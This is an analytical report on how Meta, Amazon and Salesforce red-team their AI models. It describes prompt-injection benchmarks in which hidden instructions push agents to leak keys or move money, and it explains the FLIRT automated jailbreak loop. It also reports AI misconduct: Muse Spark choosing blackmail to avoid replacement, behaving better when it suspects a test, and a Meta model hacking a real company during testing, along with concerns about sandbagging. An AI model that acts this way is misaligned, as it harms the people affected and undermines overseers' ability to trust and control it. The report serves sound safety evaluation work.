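After Meta improved the system, HandshakeAI's testers retried 34 attack directions that had worked on earlier versions, and only 2 succeeded. The testers rewrote their prompts and changed their strategies instead of replaying the old attacks, so Meta had largely fixed the kinds of jailbreak it knew about. HandshakeAI said that a few notable vulnerabilities remained.

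### Prompt injection in the April report

Meta tested AI agents against indirect prompt injection using a framework called SIREN, which includes handwritten injections and an adaptive attacker based on GOAT. Meta reports the results as pass@1 and pass@5, the chances that the attacker succeeds in a single attempt and at least once in five attempts.

One of the tests was AgentDojo, a public benchmark with 97 tasks in settings such as banking and travel booking. Meta replaced the benchmark's fixed injections with SIREN's adaptive attacker. The attacker's goal might be to transfer the user's money to a particular account. It writes an instruction, which SIREN places in an email, a calendar entry or something else the agent will read. The agent then works on the user's task, and the attacker sees the conversation and rewrites the instruction. The attacker has up to six turns to succeed. Fixed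 checks determine whether the agent completed the user's task and whether it carried out the attacker's.

Search-PI is a private test of a web research assistant that has the name, email address and employee number of a simulated user. Injected text in the search results is meant to make the assistant leak this information, give a wrong answer, recommend a phishing site or waste computing power. The Simple version combines 10 research questions with 12 malicious goals and uses real web searches. The Complex version has 30 pairs of tasks and a simulated search engine, and attackers can plant text in several places at once. Trajectory Labs, an outside company, wrote the injections for the Complex version in advance, so those attacks did not adapt to the model.

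The table gives the attack success rate after one attempt and after five.

| Test | Muse Spark | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 11.7% / 33.2% | 0.2% / 0.7% | 2.0% / 4.8% | 3.0% / 10.5% |
| Search-PI Simple | 22.2% / 64.1% | 0.5% / 2.3% | 5.3% / 21.0% | 27.1% / 72.8% |
| Search-PI Complex | 77.3% / 90.0% | 4.0% / 6.7% | 30.7% / 36.7% | 63.3% / 86.7% |

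Meta correctly concludes that prompt injection is still unsolved for all models, but some models are much more vulnerable than others. On the Complex test, a single attempt worked about 19 times as often on Muse Spark as on Claude Opus 4.6.

Meta describes its agent tests as "a forward-looking baseline, not an assessment of today's system", because Meta AI could do much less with outside tools than the tests assumed. This argument is reasonable for AgentDojo, where the attacker may be trying to move money, but weaker for Search-PI, because Meta AI could already search the web at launch. Meta ran Search-PI only on the bare model, so the report does not show how often these attacks would have worked on the product.

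Meta points instead to a separate test, in which Meta AI was good at keeping forbidden content from search results out of its answers. But in the report's example of a successful injection, the assistant answers a medical history question correctly and then adds a link to the attacker's website. A filter for forbidden content would not obviously catch anything in that answer.

Meta also argues that the single-attempt results are more realistic because attackers had no API access to help them refine their injections. But anyone could put text on a website, ask Meta AI about the page and revise the text by hand until it worked.

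### The June report

The report on Muse Spark Contemplating is much narrower. Meta ran only the tests where it expected better reasoning to matter in a chat product, and it relied on the same safeguards as before. The report has no chapter on adversarial robustness and no repeat of the full StrongREJECT v2 attack.

The report on the new version includes the cybersecurity jailbreak test from April, which combines 600 harmful requests with published attack templates. At least one template worked on 7.2% of the requests, compared with 9.0% for the original Muse Spark. The drop is mildly reassuring, but the templates are all single messages, and Muse Spark had been weakest against adaptive attacks over several turns. Meta did no new tests of the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks with tools and assumed that the new version was about as capable as the old one.

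### What changed with Muse Spark 1.1

Muse Spark 1.1 is available through an API, which lets other companies' software send requests to the model. In April, Meta assumed attackers had this kind of access so that its estimate would be cautious. In July, attackers actually had it and could automate their attempts.

The API also lets developers write their own instructions for the model and connect it to tools. An attacker can pose as a developer and write instructions designed to disable the model's refusals. Prompt injection is also a more immediate problem, because a developer may give the model access to private files or let it take actions. Meta tested the model's resistance without safeguards and recommends that developers add their own, as it did with Llama. Unlike with Llama, Meta still runs the model itself.

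Meta reports an attack success rate of 0.5% on StrongREJECT v2, or one behaviour out of 202, compared with 25.2% for the original Muse Spark under a revised judge. As with Llama 2, Meta had trained the model on examples of attacks, and the chapter on jailbreaks does not explain how similar those examples were to the attacks in the test.

On Scale AI's private FORTRESS benchmark, the average risk score fell from 20.2 to 12.3, a clear improvement but a much smaller one than on StrongREJECT. The two benchmarks measure different things, so the scoring may explain some of the difference. The July StrongREJECT results cover only the model, so readers cannot tell whether the Meta AI product still does worse.

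Meta tested hostile developer instructions separately. It used a helpful-only model to help find instructions that would work with any harmful request, and developed them against earlier versions of its own model. The attack success rate was 2.0% for Muse Spark 1.1, 3.0% for Claude Opus 4.8, 10.9% for GPT-5.5 and 49.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Meta says it calculated these rates from 65 attacks, but this cannot be right, because one success out of 65 would be 1.5% and two would be 3.1%, so a rate of 2.0% is not possible. The rates match whole numbers of successes out of 202, the number of behaviours in the benchmark.

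Resistance to prompt injection also improved. On AgentDojo, the attack success rate was 0.7% after one attempt and 2.5% after five. Gray Swan, an outside company, recorded a large improvement on its private test. The July report has no results for Search-PI, the test on which the original Muse Spark was most vulnerable, although Muse Spark 1.1 also powers Meta AI.

Meta did add SWE-PI, a test for coding agents. A programmer might ask an agent to fix a bug in software downloaded from the internet, without knowing that an attacker has hidden instructions in one of the files. In SWE-PI, the attacker always wants the agent to send out a secret key that Meta has planted in the workspace. There are two versions:

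- SWE-PI Synthetic has 21 short coding tasks. Meta hid instructions in seven kinds of places, such as code comments, log files and documentation, and gave the agent two possible ways to send out the key. This makes 294 combinations.
- SWE-PI Agent has 50 longer tasks from real Python projects and uses OpenCode, a publicly available coding agent. The hidden instructions are in documentation files that agents often read.

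Muse Spark 1.1 resisted every attack in the Synthetic version. In the Agent version, the attack success rate was 24.2% after one attempt and 68.2% after five. The Synthetic version also included injections in the same documentation files, so their location does not explain the difference. The longer tasks and more complex agent seem more likely causes, so a company could get a perfect score on a simple test and still have a serious problem.

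If the five attempts were independent and all the tasks equally vulnerable, a 24.2% success rate on one attempt would rise to 75% over five. The actual figure is not far below that, which suggests that a persistent attacker could succeed on most of the tasks, not just a few weak ones. GPT-5.5 did worse, at 51.5% for one attempt and 97.7% for five, while Claude Opus 4.8 did much better, at 1.5% and 8.3%.

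Meta says the model's own resistance is not enough and recommends restricting the agent's tools, isolating its workspace and filtering the data it sends out. SWE-PI deliberately left out such defences, so its results do not show how well a carefully protected coding agent would do.

Meta has since launched Muse, a personal agent that works with users' own accounts and services. eWEEK's *Meta Muse $300,000 Bug Bounty Security Flaw Explained* reports that a researcher got the agent to take actions its safeguards should have blocked, using a web page that imitated messages from its browsing tool. Meta says its classifiers now detect the original attack and 100 variations, but eWEEK notes that nobody has independently confirmed this.

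Some of the agent's problems were outside the model. UNN's *Vulnerability was discovered in Meta's Muse AI agent before launch*, which relays reporting by 404 Media, says that before the launch Meta's engineers found and fixed flaws that could have let a user break out of the agent's virtual machine and reach confidential databases. SIREN tests how a model responds to hostile text, so it would not have found such flaws.

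### Did Muse Spark know it was being tested?

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use. Apollo Research, an outside organisation that tests AI models for deception and similar behaviour, found that Muse Spark had the highest rate of evaluation awareness it had observed in any model. In its reasoning, Muse Spark often identified scenarios as alignment tests, named organisations such as Apollo, and gave the test as a reason for behaving well.

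Meta then had a language model search Muse Spark's reasoning for signs that it had identified a task as a possible test. These signs appeared, on average, in 17.6% of samples from public evaluations and 1.0% of samples from Meta's internal ones. The difference may be because Muse Spark learned about the public evaluations during training, or because Meta's own scenarios looked more realistic.

Meta then compared the samples that showed suspicion with those that did not. It reports a statistically significant difference in 3 of 20 evaluations, none of which concerned dangerous capabilities or affected the decision to launch. But a later passage in the report refers to 3 of 10, and the table lists only nine. The total of 20 appears to include evaluations in which Meta found no awareness, which makes the effect look less common than it was.

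In all three affected evaluations, Muse Spark did better when it suspected a test. In one, which contains questions that don't provide enough information for an answer, it correctly declined to answer in 82% of the samples where it suspected a test and 57% of the others. Meta warns that suspicion may not be the cause. An obvious trick question could make the model both more suspicious and more careful. Meta's method would also miss any cases where Muse Spark recognised a test without mentioning it in its reasoning.

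This matters for measuring progress, as one evaluation in the July report shows. The model works in a simulated office where harmful actions, such as blackmail, are the only way to protect its goals or avoid being replaced. The original Muse Spark took such actions in 47.7% of runs and Muse Spark 1.1 in 1.1%. However, Muse Spark 1.1 expressed suspicion that it was being tested in 75% of runs. It behaved harmfully in 0.3% of those runs and 4.1% of the others. Even 4.1% is far below 47.7%, so expressed suspicion cannot account for most of the change.

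Awareness of being tested also affected at least one of the red-team tests. On AgentHarm, which measures whether agents will carry out malicious tasks, about 10% of the reasoning from several versions of Muse Spark 1.1 mentioned that the scenario might be a safety test or that the request might not be genuine.

### The break-in during a test by Irregular

On 5 August 2026, Meta confirmed that one of its models had hacked another company during cybersecurity testing, according to Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). Meta said that Irregular, the outside company evaluating the model, had misconfigured the test and accidentally given the model internet access, in a statement quoted in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (Willison, 2026). The model then exploited a vulnerability in a third-party service.

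Meta did not name the company. Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* cites unnamed sources who identified the model as Muse Spark 1.1. One of them said the model had also changed the company's internal systems.

Hindustan Times' *Meta's AI model ‘hacked’ another company's systems during testing* reports that Irregular said this was the same problem with the test environment that Anthropic had disclosed the week before, and that it did not involve a "sandbox escape or a sophisticated cyber action". In a case at OpenAI, by contrast, an agent found its own way onto the internet through a previously unknown vulnerability, according to Reuters. Irregular's explanation covers only how Meta's model got online, so it is less reassuring about what the model did next.

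It would be useful to know whether the model could tell that its target was real. Knowingly continuing to attack a real company would be much more worrying than following the testers' instructions in the belief that the network was still simulated.

If the sources are right about the model, the incident also shows the limits of cybersecurity benchmarks. In the July report, Muse Spark 1.1 had a success rate of only 0.5% on CyScenarioBench, one of the hardest tests, but a real company can be easier to attack than a difficult benchmark. Meta had already said that it could not rule out a high cyber risk without safeguards, but those safeguards mainly work by refusing harmful requests and monitoring users. They offer little protection when an authorised tester is measuring how well the model can attack, so the test environment has to contain the model.

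In *Meta AI breaches external firm during security testing sandbox error*, Huo (2026) described Meta's statement as "very brief and vague". Meta said it was still investigating and promised to publish a full retrospective once it had all the facts.

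## How does Amazon test its Nova models?

Amazon launched Nova, its family of general-purpose AI models, in December 2024. Customers use the models through Amazon Bedrock, a service from its cloud division, AWS. Amazon therefore keeps control of the weights, as Meta does with Muse Spark, and can filter the models' inputs and outputs.

Many outside firms have tested Nova, and one study of whether it helps people plan attacks had nearly 800 participants. Amazon has published much less about what the testers found. Its technical reports on the two generations of Nova give no attack success rates from red teaming, and most of the available numbers come from separate papers on narrower questions.

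### Internal, external and automated red teaming

*The Amazon Nova Family of Models* (2025), the technical report on the first generation, describes attacks by Amazon's staff, outside specialists and an automated program. Amazon says its staff tested the model in all eight categories of its responsible-AI policy: fairness, explainability, privacy and security, safety, controllability, veracity and robustness, governance, and transparency. But the report lists only five of these as governing the model's behaviour, and it is hard to see how a hostile prompt could test governance, for example.

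Amazon uses fixed benchmarks for prompts that state a harmful request openly, and red teaming for prompts that disguise it. Its analysts and subject specialists developed more than 300 attack techniques. They started with handwritten prompts and varied the wording, structure or medium, then assessed how well each variation worked and whether it was new to that version of the model. They also combined techniques and hid hostile content in innocent-looking images. The number of techniques shows that Amazon prepared thoroughly, but the report does not give the number that worked, and the count depends on how finely testers divide up similar attacks.

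Four outside groups tested the first models:

| Tester | Area | What the group did |
|---|---|---|
| ActiveFence, a content-moderation and AI safety firm | Harmful content and security | Wrote over 9,700 hostile prompts in 20 categories |
| Deloitte | Biological weapons | Asked 30 questions, then followed up on worrying answers |
| Gomes Group, Carnegie Mellon University | Chemistry | Ran automated tests with 39 hazardous and 362 common chemicals, and two manual tests on buying chemicals and mixing them remotely |
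| Nemesys Insights, a firm that assesses national-security risks | Radiological and nuclear materials | Had eight experts plan attacks in two scenarios over six hours |

The report gives almost no results. It says that when the Gomes Group asked for chemicals' hazard ratings, the models were about as accurate over several messages as in a single one, but it does not give the accuracy. Those ratings are printed on warning labels, so a good score would mostly indicate useful knowledge.

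When testers or benchmarks revealed a weakness, Amazon collected similar examples and added them to the next round of training, much as Meta did with Llama 2.

### How FLIRT works

The automated part is an adaptation of an Amazon research method called Feedback Loop In-context Red Teaming, or FLIRT. It relies on in-context learning, which means that a language model picks up a pattern from examples in its prompt, without any retraining. Mehrabi, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *FLIRT*, describe a loop like this:

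1. People write a handful of prompts that are likely to make the target produce something unsafe.
2. The attacking model receives these prompts as examples and writes a new one in the same vein.
3. The target responds to the new prompt.
4. A classifier judges whether the response is unsafe.
5. If the attack worked, the new prompt can replace one of the examples, and the attacking model uses the updated list to write its next attempt.

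The choice of which example to replace turns out to matter a lot. If the program always drops the oldest one, the handwritten prompts soon disappear and the attacks can drift away from their original purpose. Replacing only the newest example avoids this, but may not find the most effective attacks. A third strategy gives each possible list of examples, X, a score:

Score(X) = λ₁O₁(X) + λ₂O₂(X) + … + λₙOₙ(X)

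Each O measures one aim, such as effectiveness or variety, and each λ sets how much that aim counts. When a new prompt succeeds, the program tries it in every position on the list and keeps the list with the highest score, or the old list if none scores higher.

Mehrabi and colleagues tried this mainly on Stable Diffusion, an image generator, running 1,000 rounds from each of three sets of starting prompts. With the scoring strategy, 85.2% of the prompts made the standard model produce unsafe images, compared with 33.6% for an earlier automated method. For the version with the strongest safety settings, the rates were 41.0% and 14.1%.

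The highest success rate in the main experiment was 90.8%, but only 30.8% of the prompts in that test were unique, because the attacking model had found something that worked and kept repeating it. Giving variety more weight in the score fixes this but lowers the success rate. A company looking for weaknesses would probably accept the lower rate, since it learns very little from repeats of the same attack.

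In another experiment, the researchers also aimed to make the prompts look harmless, and the share that a classifier labeled toxic fell from 82.7% to 6.7%. The attacks still worked 53.6% of the time, so an input filter for offensive wording would have missed most of them.

FLIRT's results depend on the accuracy of the classifier that judges the images. Mehrabi and colleagues flipped up to 20% of the classifier's verdicts at random and still recorded a success rate of 77.6%, which suggests that the method tolerates random errors. The test doesn't address consistent errors. If a classifier always mistakes a certain kind of harmless image for an unsafe one, FLIRT will learn to produce more of those images.

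The FLIRT paper tests only one text model, GPT-Neo, a small model from 2021. FLIRT's best strategy succeeded against it 52.4% of the time, compared with 9.9% for the earlier method. These results give little idea of how well FLIRT works against Nova. For Nova, Amazon extended the method to several languages and media and to multi-turn conversations, and also used it to look for false refusals.

### What the Nova 2 report and the service cards add

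In December 2025, Amazon published a technical report on Nova 2, a family of four models. The company kept the same three kinds of red teaming and extended the automated kind to agents, which matters because agents can take harmful actions as well as produce harmful text. It also used more outside testers. ActiveFence and the data company Innodata tested selected areas, while Chatterbox Labs, Gray Swan and three other firms assessed the models' guardrails.

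But the new report is less specific than the first. It refers readers to the first report for details of the red teaming, gives no new count of techniques or prompts, and doesn't describe what each firm did. Amazon says its internal benchmarks "confirm consistent rejection of unsafe prompts", but doesn't give a refusal rate.

AWS also publishes service cards for the Nova models, and AWS (2024) announced the first ones in the month the models came out. Amazon's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) includes a passage that appears to come from one of these cards. The passage lists automated and manual red teaming among the tests, again without results. It also explains that Amazon filters the customer's prompt before the model answers, then filters the answer before returning it. A test through Bedrock would therefore normally cover these filters as well as the model.

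AWS's card *Amazon Nova 2 Lite* recommends that customers test the service on their own content for each use case. Meta's card for Llama 4 similarly recommends that developers do their own safety testing.

### The collaboration with Chatterbox Labs

Companies often bring in outside testers when a model is nearly finished, which leaves little time to fix what they find. But when testing starts earlier and happens more often, engineers who keep seeing the same test can end up training the model to pass it. *Integrating Safety Testing into GenAI Development*, a conference poster by Dupuy, Battersby and colleagues, explains how Amazon and Chatterbox Labs, now part of Red Hat, tried to avoid both problems with Nova 2.

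Chatterbox installed its automated testing software inside Amazon's network, so the testers could attack each new checkpoint (a version of the model saved during training) soon after it became available. People from both companies ran the tests and met every two weeks to discuss them. A separate Amazon team trained the model and received the overall results and descriptions of the jailbreak techniques. Neither that team nor the Amazon employees on the testing team could see the test prompts.

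This is a better safeguard than most companies describe, but the training team knew which techniques worked and could write its own examples of them. Improvement on the hidden prompts would show that the model had learned to resist those techniques in general, not that it could resist a technique nobody had tried.

The poster shows attack success rates only in charts and describes the changes in words. Nova's coding ability improved during training, but its resistance to attack did not improve steadily. In one example, a later checkpoint resisted attacks better than an early one but slightly worse than one in between. Adding more safety data did not always help, partly because Amazon was also adding examples to prevent false refusals and had to balance resisting jailbreaks against following instructions.

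The two latest versions had similar average success rates, but different techniques worked on them, so a company that looked only at the average would have missed the change. The software also combined techniques, which uncovered attacks with higher success rates.

Dupuy and colleagues say Nova also improved on Amazon's separate internal tests, but acknowledge that the work with Chatterbox does not account for all of the improvement. They had no comparison model trained without the outside testing, so the size of its contribution is unclear.

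They also had to update the judge as the model's answers changed, to keep its accuracy above 95%. That accuracy may not be enough when successful attacks are rare. If 2% of attacks succeed and the judge mislabels 5% of both successes and failures, the measured success rate would be almost 7%, and most of the recorded successes would be mistakes. Changing the judge between checkpoints can also change the measured rate, unless the testers rescore the old answers with the new judge.

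### ActiveFence's test of Nova Premier

ActiveFence, since renamed Alice, also tested Nova Premier, the most capable first-generation model. According to Alice's *Validate Model Safety and Benchmark Against Competitors for Responsible Deployment* (2026), its specialists wrote prompts by hand for all eight of Amazon's categories and attacked the model through Bedrock before release. The firm calls the evaluation blind, by which it means Amazon's assumptions and familiarity with the model did not influence the testers.

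Alice says it found Nova Premier "safer than its competitor models". It doesn't name the competitors or give the number of prompts, the success rates or the rules for judging an answer. It also says its experts found weaknesses that automated tests would have missed, but doesn't describe them.

The source is a sales page for Alice's own service and includes a quotation from an Amazon manager. Alice has an interest in showing both that its testers find problems and that its customer's model is safe. The page is decent evidence that the test took place, but very weak evidence that Nova Premier was safer than other models.

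### The Frontier Model Safety Framework

Amazon's most detailed results concern catastrophic misuse. It published its Frontier Model Safety Framework at the Paris AI summit in 2025, with a critical threshold in each of three areas:

- **Weapons:** the model gives expert-level, interactive help beyond what public sources offer, so that a non-expert can reliably produce and deploy a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
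- **Cyberattacks:** the model enables a non-expert to find and exploit high-value vulnerabilities beyond what existing public tools and research allow.
- **Automated AI research:** the model can replace human researchers and fully automate the work on frontier models that would pose severe risks.

If a model crosses a threshold, Amazon must add safeguards or pause its deployment. These thresholds are high. Under Meta's framework, the standard is whether a model could contribute substantially to a threat scenario, and Muse Spark met it for chemical and biological weapons. A model could meet Meta's standard and still stay below Amazon's threshold if it could not reliably take a non-expert through the whole process. A model that Amazon rates "below the threshold" could therefore be quite similar to one that Meta rates "high risk."

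### Nova Premier under the framework

Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues (2025) report in *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier under the Frontier Model* that Nova Premier scored higher than its predecessor, Nova Pro, on tests of knowledge relevant to weapons. The largest gains were in laboratory procedure. On ProtocolQA, where the model has to correct an error in a biology protocol, accuracy rose from 34% for Nova Pro to 48% for Nova Premier.

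Nemesys Insights then asked Nova Premier 120 biology questions, half on synthetic biology and half on microbiology and delivery systems. Three experts scored each answer without seeing each other's scores. The paper describes the scoring only as blind, so they may also not have known the source of each answer. The model refused 17% of the questions, partly deflected 18% and directly answered the other 65% (78 questions). The experts had marked 44 of those 78 as questions the model should definitely not answer. It directly answered 61% of all the questions with that label. The direct answers scored 8.7 out of 10 for accuracy and 6.6 for completeness.

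Nemesys concluded that Nova Premier routinely showed a capability that was "necessary but not sufficient" to cross the threshold for biological weapons, and Amazon concluded that the model was safe to release. These conclusions are compatible because the threshold concerns what a non-expert could achieve with the model's help, and answering questions is only part of that. Still, the model answered most of the questions that experts wanted it to refuse. That is a poor result for its safeguards, and readers who saw only Amazon's conclusion would not know about it.

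The exercise also did not compare people working with and without the model, as an uplift study would, although Krishna and colleagues list uplift studies among their methods. Amazon says it planned more rigorous evaluations for later releases.

Nova Premier answered cybersecurity knowledge questions better than Nova Pro but did no better on 40 capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model has to break into a system or decode a file to find a hidden string. Amazon's security teams also tried to get Nova Premier to write malware that would escape detection and to find serious flaws in old versions of open-source software. They concluded that its refusals and filters worked well enough.

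That conclusion doesn't address the question in the framework, because a threshold for dangerous capabilities is about what the model can do, and the safest assumption is that somebody will eventually get around the safeguards. In at least one of the 40 challenges, Amazon's content filters stopped the model before it could produce a working exploit. Krishna and colleagues also suggest that the model left several other attacks unfinished because of its safety training rather than a lack of knowledge. If they are right, the test underestimated what a successful jailbreak could get out of Nova Premier. Meta avoided this problem with Muse Spark by testing a helpful-only version. Amazon says in its G7 report that it uses "maximal capability assessments", which is difficult to reconcile with leaving the filters on.

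METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI capabilities, reviewed the tests on AI research. It examined the model's work on six tasks from RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning engineering problems, and found that every solution either failed or fell well short of the reference solution. It also read logs from simulations in which several copies of the model worked or competed on a research project. METR saw no sign of sabotage or deception, but it raised the same issue, that the filters had been active, and recommended repeating some tests without them to help rule out sandbagging (deliberately performing badly on a test).

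In those simulations, one AI agent invented the scenarios and a group of judge models looked for unsafe behaviour, such as circumventing safeguards. The judges flagged 32.2% of Nova Premier's agents, compared with 17.4% of Nova Pro's. They flagged at least one problem in 56% of Premier's scenarios, compared with 33% of Pro's. Amazon suggests that a more capable model behaves in more complex ways, which gives the judges more to flag. That may partly explain the difference, but the rate nearly doubled and the paper doesn't describe any of the flagged behaviour. Amazon says only that none of it crossed a critical threshold.

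### Nova 2 Lite under the framework

The next evaluation, described in *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (Krishna, Memelli and colleagues, 2026), included an uplift study by Nemesys with nearly 800 participants, about 13 times as many as in Meta's hacking study with Llama 3.

Nemesys judged Nova 2 Lite to be below the overall threshold for weapons but found a "meaningful" uplift in the radiological part. People who had the model's help did better on the scientific and technical side of planning an attack. Amazon responded by adding to its filters and monitoring. This is the clearest example in Amazon's publications of an outside test leading to a specific change.

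The paper devotes only a paragraph to the study. It does not describe the tasks, comparison groups or scoring, or give the size of any effect. It also reports no repeat of the test with the new filters, so readers cannot check whether the filters work. Krishna and colleagues say the results for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons confirm that the existing safety systems are effective. This suggests that the participants used the model with its safeguards on. If so, the study again measured the protected service and could have missed information that the safeguards blocked.

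The missing details matter more because of the models' scores on the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks how to solve problems in difficult laboratory work. Expert virologists average 22.1%, even with internet access, while Nova 2 Lite scored 29% and Nova Premier 30%. Doing well on written questions does not mean that a model could guide a beginner through the work, but a benchmark can no longer rule this out by showing that the model knows less than an expert.

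For cybersecurity, Amazon's testers connected Nova 2 Lite to Hack The Box, a training platform with simulated company networks. The challenges were private, so the model could not have seen their solutions during training. The model first worked alone. Where it failed, the testers gave it more information about the scenario, and finally had a person work alongside it. Amazon found a marginal improvement in attacks on cloud systems and concluded that the model did not cross the threshold. Nemesys and METR covered the other two areas, but Amazon names no outside reviewer for cybersecurity.

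The paper tends to present the model's failures as good behaviour. In one reverse-engineering challenge, Nova 2 Lite got the size of a data field wrong and could not finish. The paper lists this among results that supposedly show the model's abilities "naturally align with legitimate security education". A simpler explanation is that the model was not very good at this kind of attack. That is reassuring for now, but it offers no protection once a model is more capable.

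METR again concluded that the model did not cross the threshold for automated AI research. In its statement, METR was careful about the evidence, which was mainly RE-Bench transcripts and benchmark scores that Amazon had supplied. Amazon also gave METR information to help rule out a serious underestimate of the model, so METR's confidence depends partly on what Amazon told it.

Amazon claims in both framework papers that external reviewers agree the model is safe for public release. In the statement Amazon prints, METR gives an opinion on one threshold and does not say the model is safe to release. Nemesys assessed another threshold. Amazon quotes neither firm as having judged Nova's overall safety.

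It is also unclear whether customers had access to Nova 2 Lite before Amazon added the new filters. AWS gives 2 December 2025 as the model's launch date, and the framework requires a risk assessment before deployment. Amazon's technical report from that month says the model was below the weapons threshold according to "current evaluations", but also that assessments were continuing. The detailed paper from January 2026 does not date the radiological finding or the new filters.

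### Products built on Nova

Nova Act, Amazon's service for building agents that operate websites and other software, runs on a custom version of Nova 2 Lite. Krishna and colleagues say their results are therefore also "indicative" for that version. This inference is reasonable for weapons knowledge, provided the customisation did not weaken the model's refusals, but the results offer little evidence about the more ordinary risks of an agent that uses a browser.

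None of the framework's thresholds covers attacks through instructions hidden in web pages, such as one that tells Nova Act to change the delivery address while it fills in a company's order on a supplier's website. A useful test would measure how often such instructions work, as Meta did with AgentDojo and SWE-PI, and whether Nova Act's other controls stop the order from going through. Amazon is aware of the problem, since its first Nova report lists unauthorised actions and the theft of sensitive data among the risks it prepared for. The Nova 2 report says Amazon ran automated tests on agents, but it gives no results for them.

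The red-teaming sections of the Nova reports do not cover Alexa+, the generative AI version of Amazon's voice assistant, or Amazon Q, its assistant for programmers and businesses. Amazon says its G7 report focuses on the Nova models, although the company uses AI in many of its businesses. Outsiders can look for flaws through a university contest called the Nova AI Challenge and through a bug bounty.

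AWS's *Generative AI Development Disclosure* applies to its services in general. It says that testing "may include" automated and human evaluation and simulations of real use, which commits AWS to very little. Its example is the evaluation of Nova Premier for weapons and other critical risks. Amazon's similar page, also titled *Generative AI Development Disclosure*, uses the same example. Testing Nova Premier on biology does not show customers whether malicious instructions in a document could make Amazon Q act against its user.

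## How does Salesforce test CRM assistants and agents?

Salesforce sells customer relationship management (CRM) software, which companies use to track customers, sales and support cases. Its AI assistant for this software, Einstein Copilot, has become Agentforce, a platform that companies use to build their own agents.

A CRM agent is an attractive target because it can look up confidential records, read text written by strangers, and draft messages or take other actions. Someone who fills in the contact form on a company's website may be writing straight into the database that the agent reads. If the agent mistakes part of the enquiry for an instruction, it could retrieve confidential records and may be able to send them out.

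Salesforce has published a good deal about how it organises red teaming, but few results. Most of the tests it describes involve a user typing into a model or an assistant, but a critical flaw that outsiders found in Agentforce in 2025 could be exploited through a web form.

### Malicious use and benign misuse

Salesforce tests for benign misuse as well as malicious use because most people who use its products are logged-in employees of its customers who aren't trying to break anything. One of them might ask about "Acme Kinc" instead of "Acme Inc." and get an unexpected response. In a CRM system, a mistake like this could lead a salesperson to send one customer the prices agreed with another.

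The division works less well for indirect prompt injection, where the user means no harm and the attacker is someone else. Salesforce says its users are unlikely to be malicious, but that doesn't cover outsiders, who can fill in a contact form without an account.

### How Salesforce prepares a test

Several teams take part in the testing, including the Office of Ethical and Humane Use. Responsible AI & Technology designs many of the tests, Offensive Security contributes people who normally attack conventional software, and AI Research builds models and helps test them.

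According to a Salesforce post on its testing infrastructure, the product team fills in a form before a test, describing how the product will work and what safeguards it has. Product managers for responsible AI decide whether the product needs a Product Ethics Review, which classifies the possible harms. Specialists then design tests around those risks, log bugs and write a report for the company's leadership. They test again after the product team makes fixes.

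Salesforce recommends having four things in place:

- **Data that suits the product.** To test a tool that summarises customer-service calls, transcripts of sales calls may be a decent substitute, but the transcript of a cooking video would be useless. Testers can also have a language model add harmful language to a transcript and check whether it appears in the summary. Each item needs an identifier and a known origin, and few people should be able to edit it, so that another team can repeat the test.
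- **Programmatic access.** Testers need to send hundreds of inputs to the product by running code. This is easy if the engineers built an API, but otherwise somebody may have to write special software for the test.
- **A taxonomy.** Salesforce means agreed definitions for judging the outputs, such as what counts as toxic in this particular product. An attack taxonomy, by contrast, lists ways of attacking.
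- **A test plan.** The testers and the product team agree on the goals and the technical work in advance.

Salesforce admits that it doesn't always follow this sensible advice and sometimes has to assemble data ad hoc or work from a less detailed plan. It recommends setting thresholds for judging outputs but does not publish any, so readers cannot tell how bad a result would have to be to delay a launch.

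The process also depends on people recognising the risks early. If nobody mentions on the form that a product reads enquiries from the public, the reviewers may not think to test it with hostile enquiries.

### The internal bug bounty and the outside vendor

One of the few results Salesforce has published concerns Agentforce for Developers, a tool that helps programmers write code for Salesforce applications. *Ethical Hacking Practices Prove Successful in Building Trusted AI Products* (Cha, Lugo and Tan) describes an internal bug bounty in which employees reported suspected flaws. The company paid a cash prize for the submission that scored highest on a rubric covering bias, safety and privacy. Some employees looked at whether the tool might use attributes such as gender when it wrote code to predict what customers would buy. A company that deployed such code could treat its customers unfairly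 without anyone noticing.

The Responsible AI team then wrote additional hostile prompts by hand to cover risks the submissions had missed. It started with broad categories, such as truthfulness and fairness, and later narrowed them to problems more specific to the product, such as leaks of sensitive content. Cha and colleagues say new guardrails reduced problematic outputs from hostile prompts by 90%.

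This figure is hard to interpret because they don't give the number of prompts or the starting rate. A fall from 50% to 5% is a 90% reduction, but so is a fall from 1% to 0.1%. They also don't say whether the team wrote new prompts after adding the guardrails. If it reused the old ones, the figure could overstate the improvement, as it would have in Meta's Rainbow Teaming experiment. They give no figure for false refusals either.

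Salesforce also hired an outside vendor to attack the tool. Cha and colleagues call this penetration testing, but the vendor was looking for biased or toxic outputs. Cha and colleagues do not report any results.

Their advice on hiring a vendor is more informative. They recommend choosing one that has worked in the same field, showing it examples of good and bad attack prompts, and checking samples during the work. They also recommend limiting the test to one product or a few risks, which they say produces more and better findings than trying to break everything at once. That is probably true, but it makes the choice of risks very important, because a vendor hired to look for biased and toxic outputs has little reason to check whether a hidden instruction can steal data.

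### The xGen exercise

xGen is Salesforce's own family of language models, which it uses for research and in some products. Salesforce's *Red Teaming xGen Text-Generation Model for Safety* describes a hackathon in which more than 100 employees attacked a chat version of the model over several weeks, either online or in Palo Alto. They wrote thousands of prompts.

The organisers suggested seven areas to explore. Participants could try to get the model to reveal customer data, spread misinformation or disparage a company. They could also try to make it contradict itself, do something in another language that it wouldn't do in English, fall for a known prompt injection, or write inefficient code. Checking for inefficient code is closer to ordinary quality testing than to an attack.

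Testers in earlier exercises had disliked copying prompts into a spreadsheet, so this time the software recorded everything automatically. Participants could change the system prompt, clear the conversation and use any language. They could also stay anonymous, and most of the more unusual attacks came from people who did. Perhaps anonymity made them feel freer to try offensive or strange ideas.

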